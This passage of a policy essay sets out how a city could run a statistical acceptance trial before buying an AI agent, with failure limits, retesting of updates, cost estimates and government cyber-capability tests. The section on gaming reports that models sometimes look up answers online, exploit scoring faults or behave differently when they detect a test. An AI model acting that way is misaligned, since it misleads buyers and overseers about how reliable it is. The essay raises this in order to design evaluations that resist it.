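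A separate EU code of practice covers general-purpose models. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that the code's safety chapter requires evaluations to be reproducible and their results to apply outside the test. That is a good standard for any test of an agent, but the chapter deals with severe risks too.

### An acceptance trial

A government can set conditions on its own purchases without a new law. In March 2026 NIST's AI center agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys for US federal agencies, evaluate AI in real work. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) mentions guidelines for testing systems before use and tools for measuring them afterwards. In August NIST released a draft method for designing such tests. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework*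 (2026), organizations would use it to build their own evaluations instead of one-size-fits-all tests.

An acceptance trial is a test that a product has to pass before the buyer accepts it. Suppose a city wants an agent to process 50,000 business license renewals a year. It should first decide how many failures it can tolerate, which depends on the harm they do:

highest acceptable failure rate = clerks' failure rate + saving per case / harm per failure

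If clerks get 2% of renewals wrong, the agent saves $15 per case, and a wrong decision does $500 of harm on average, the limit on the agent's error rate is 5%. That is the clerks' 2% plus 3 percentage points, which is $15 divided by $500. If a wrong decision did $50,000 of harm, the agent's error rate could be only 0.03 percentage points higher than the clerks'.

The trial could then work like this:

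1. The city draws 311 renewals at random from those arriving over a month. Clerks decide them as usual, and the agent's decisions have no effect.
2. The vendor delivers the version it intends to sell. It can practice on other renewals but never sees the ones in the trial.
3. The agent processes each renewal once without human help. Every trial counts, and a crash is a failure.
4. Two experienced clerks grade the decisions without knowing whether a colleague or the agent made them.
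5. The agent passes if it gets no more than nine renewals wrong.

With these numbers, an agent whose true failure rate is 5% or more has less than a 5% chance of passing. By the rule of three, a much smaller trial of about 60 cases would establish the same limit, but only if the agent made no mistakes, and many good agents would fail that test.

| Trials | Failures allowed | Chance of passing with a true failure rate of 1% | With 2% | With 5% |
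| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 59 | 0 | 55% | 30% | 5% |
| 181 | 4 | 96% | 70% | 5% |
| 311 | 9 | More than 99% | 90% | 5% |

An agent that matches the clerks' 2% error rate would fail the shortest trial 70% of the time but the longest only 10%. A city that can't run 311 cases can choose a smaller trial, but it will probably turn away more agents that are good enough.

The city could learn more by running 40 of the renewals five times each, as Princeton suggests, with the request reworded or a fault introduced in some runs. These extra runs shouldn't count towards the 311, but they would show whether the agent fails on particular kinds of renewal, which the city could then leave to clerks.

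The Nate allegations show why the city should also control where the agent runs. If the agent runs on the vendor's servers, the city can't easily tell whether a person is helping it. Running it on the city's computers, with a full record of its actions and no outside access except to the model, makes hidden help much harder.

Rare disasters require different safeguards. Showing that an agent deletes a database less than once in 10,000 trials would take about 30,000 trials without a deletion. It is easier to deny the agent permission to delete anything, or to have a person approve each deletion. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) recommends ways to undo an agent's actions, especially when nobody reviews those actions first.

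The same response recommends retesting at regular intervals, because an update can make an agent less reliable even if its accuracy improves. The contract should therefore require the vendor to announce updates and keep the old version available until the new one passes. A major update, such as a new model, needs the full trial. For a minor one, the city could use 100 new cases and reject the update if more than five fail. This would catch an agent whose failure rate had risen from 2% to 10% about 94% of the time, and would wrongly reject one still at 2% only about 2% of the time. It would catch a smaller rise, to 5%, only 38% of the time, so clerks should also keep checking a random sample of the agent's real decisions.

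### Cost, gaming and outdated tests

Vendors and agencies may object that such trials cost too much. If each of two graders spends ten minutes per case, grading the city's trial takes about 104 hours and costs about $6,200 at $60 an hour. For comparison, each additional percentage point in the failure rate would do $250,000 of harm a year. The objection is stronger for small towns and for long projects. Towns with similar work could share a trial, but nobody can run 311 trials of a job that takes a month. For jobs that long, an agency should buy the agent as an assistant and budget for someone to check its work.

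A harder problem is that vendors, or the agents themselves, may game the trial. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that models sometimes search for answers online or exploit faults in the scoring, and may behave differently when they detect a test. New cases from ordinary work help with all of this, because their answers aren't online and they look like the rest of the agent's work. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST has started a program of general tests that also use data the models haven't seen, beginning with models that interpret images. The program therefore won't yet help someone buying an office agent.

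Choosing a winner from many vendors can also mislead the buyer. If ten vendors enter the city's trial and every agent has a true failure rate of 5%, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes. Testing the winner again on new cases cuts the chance of buying such an agent to about 2%. A vendor that can retake the trial as often as it likes also gets more chances to pass by luck, so the contract should limit the number of attempts.

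Models may soon outgrow any benchmark, which is a good reason not to write a benchmark score into law. A law or contract that specifies the test procedure lasts longer, because the buyer draws new cases each time and the failure limit depends on harm, which changes more slowly than AI does. Monitoring after launch is less developed, and Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in a report for NIST, describe its best practices and validated methods as at an early stage. Agencies can still start with the simplest method, having people regrade a random sample of cases.

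### Why misuse rules shouldn't wait

All of this applies to agents that people want to depend on. A legislator worried about cyberattacks should look at pass@k instead, since an attacker needs only one success.

A law that applied only once agents completed attacks 80% of the time would come too late. An agent that succeeds about one time in 15 could take another two to four years to reach 80%, based on the estimates used above for METR's tasks. Attackers could use it throughout that time, and the vendor could truthfully describe it as unreliable.

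Some governments already test for dangerous abilities before agents are dependable. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint British and American test of the model. One benchmark measured whether a model could develop a given software weakness into a complete attack. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August the White House finalized a framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced US models. The framework is voluntary, so a legislator who wants every developer to take part would have to make the tests compulsory.
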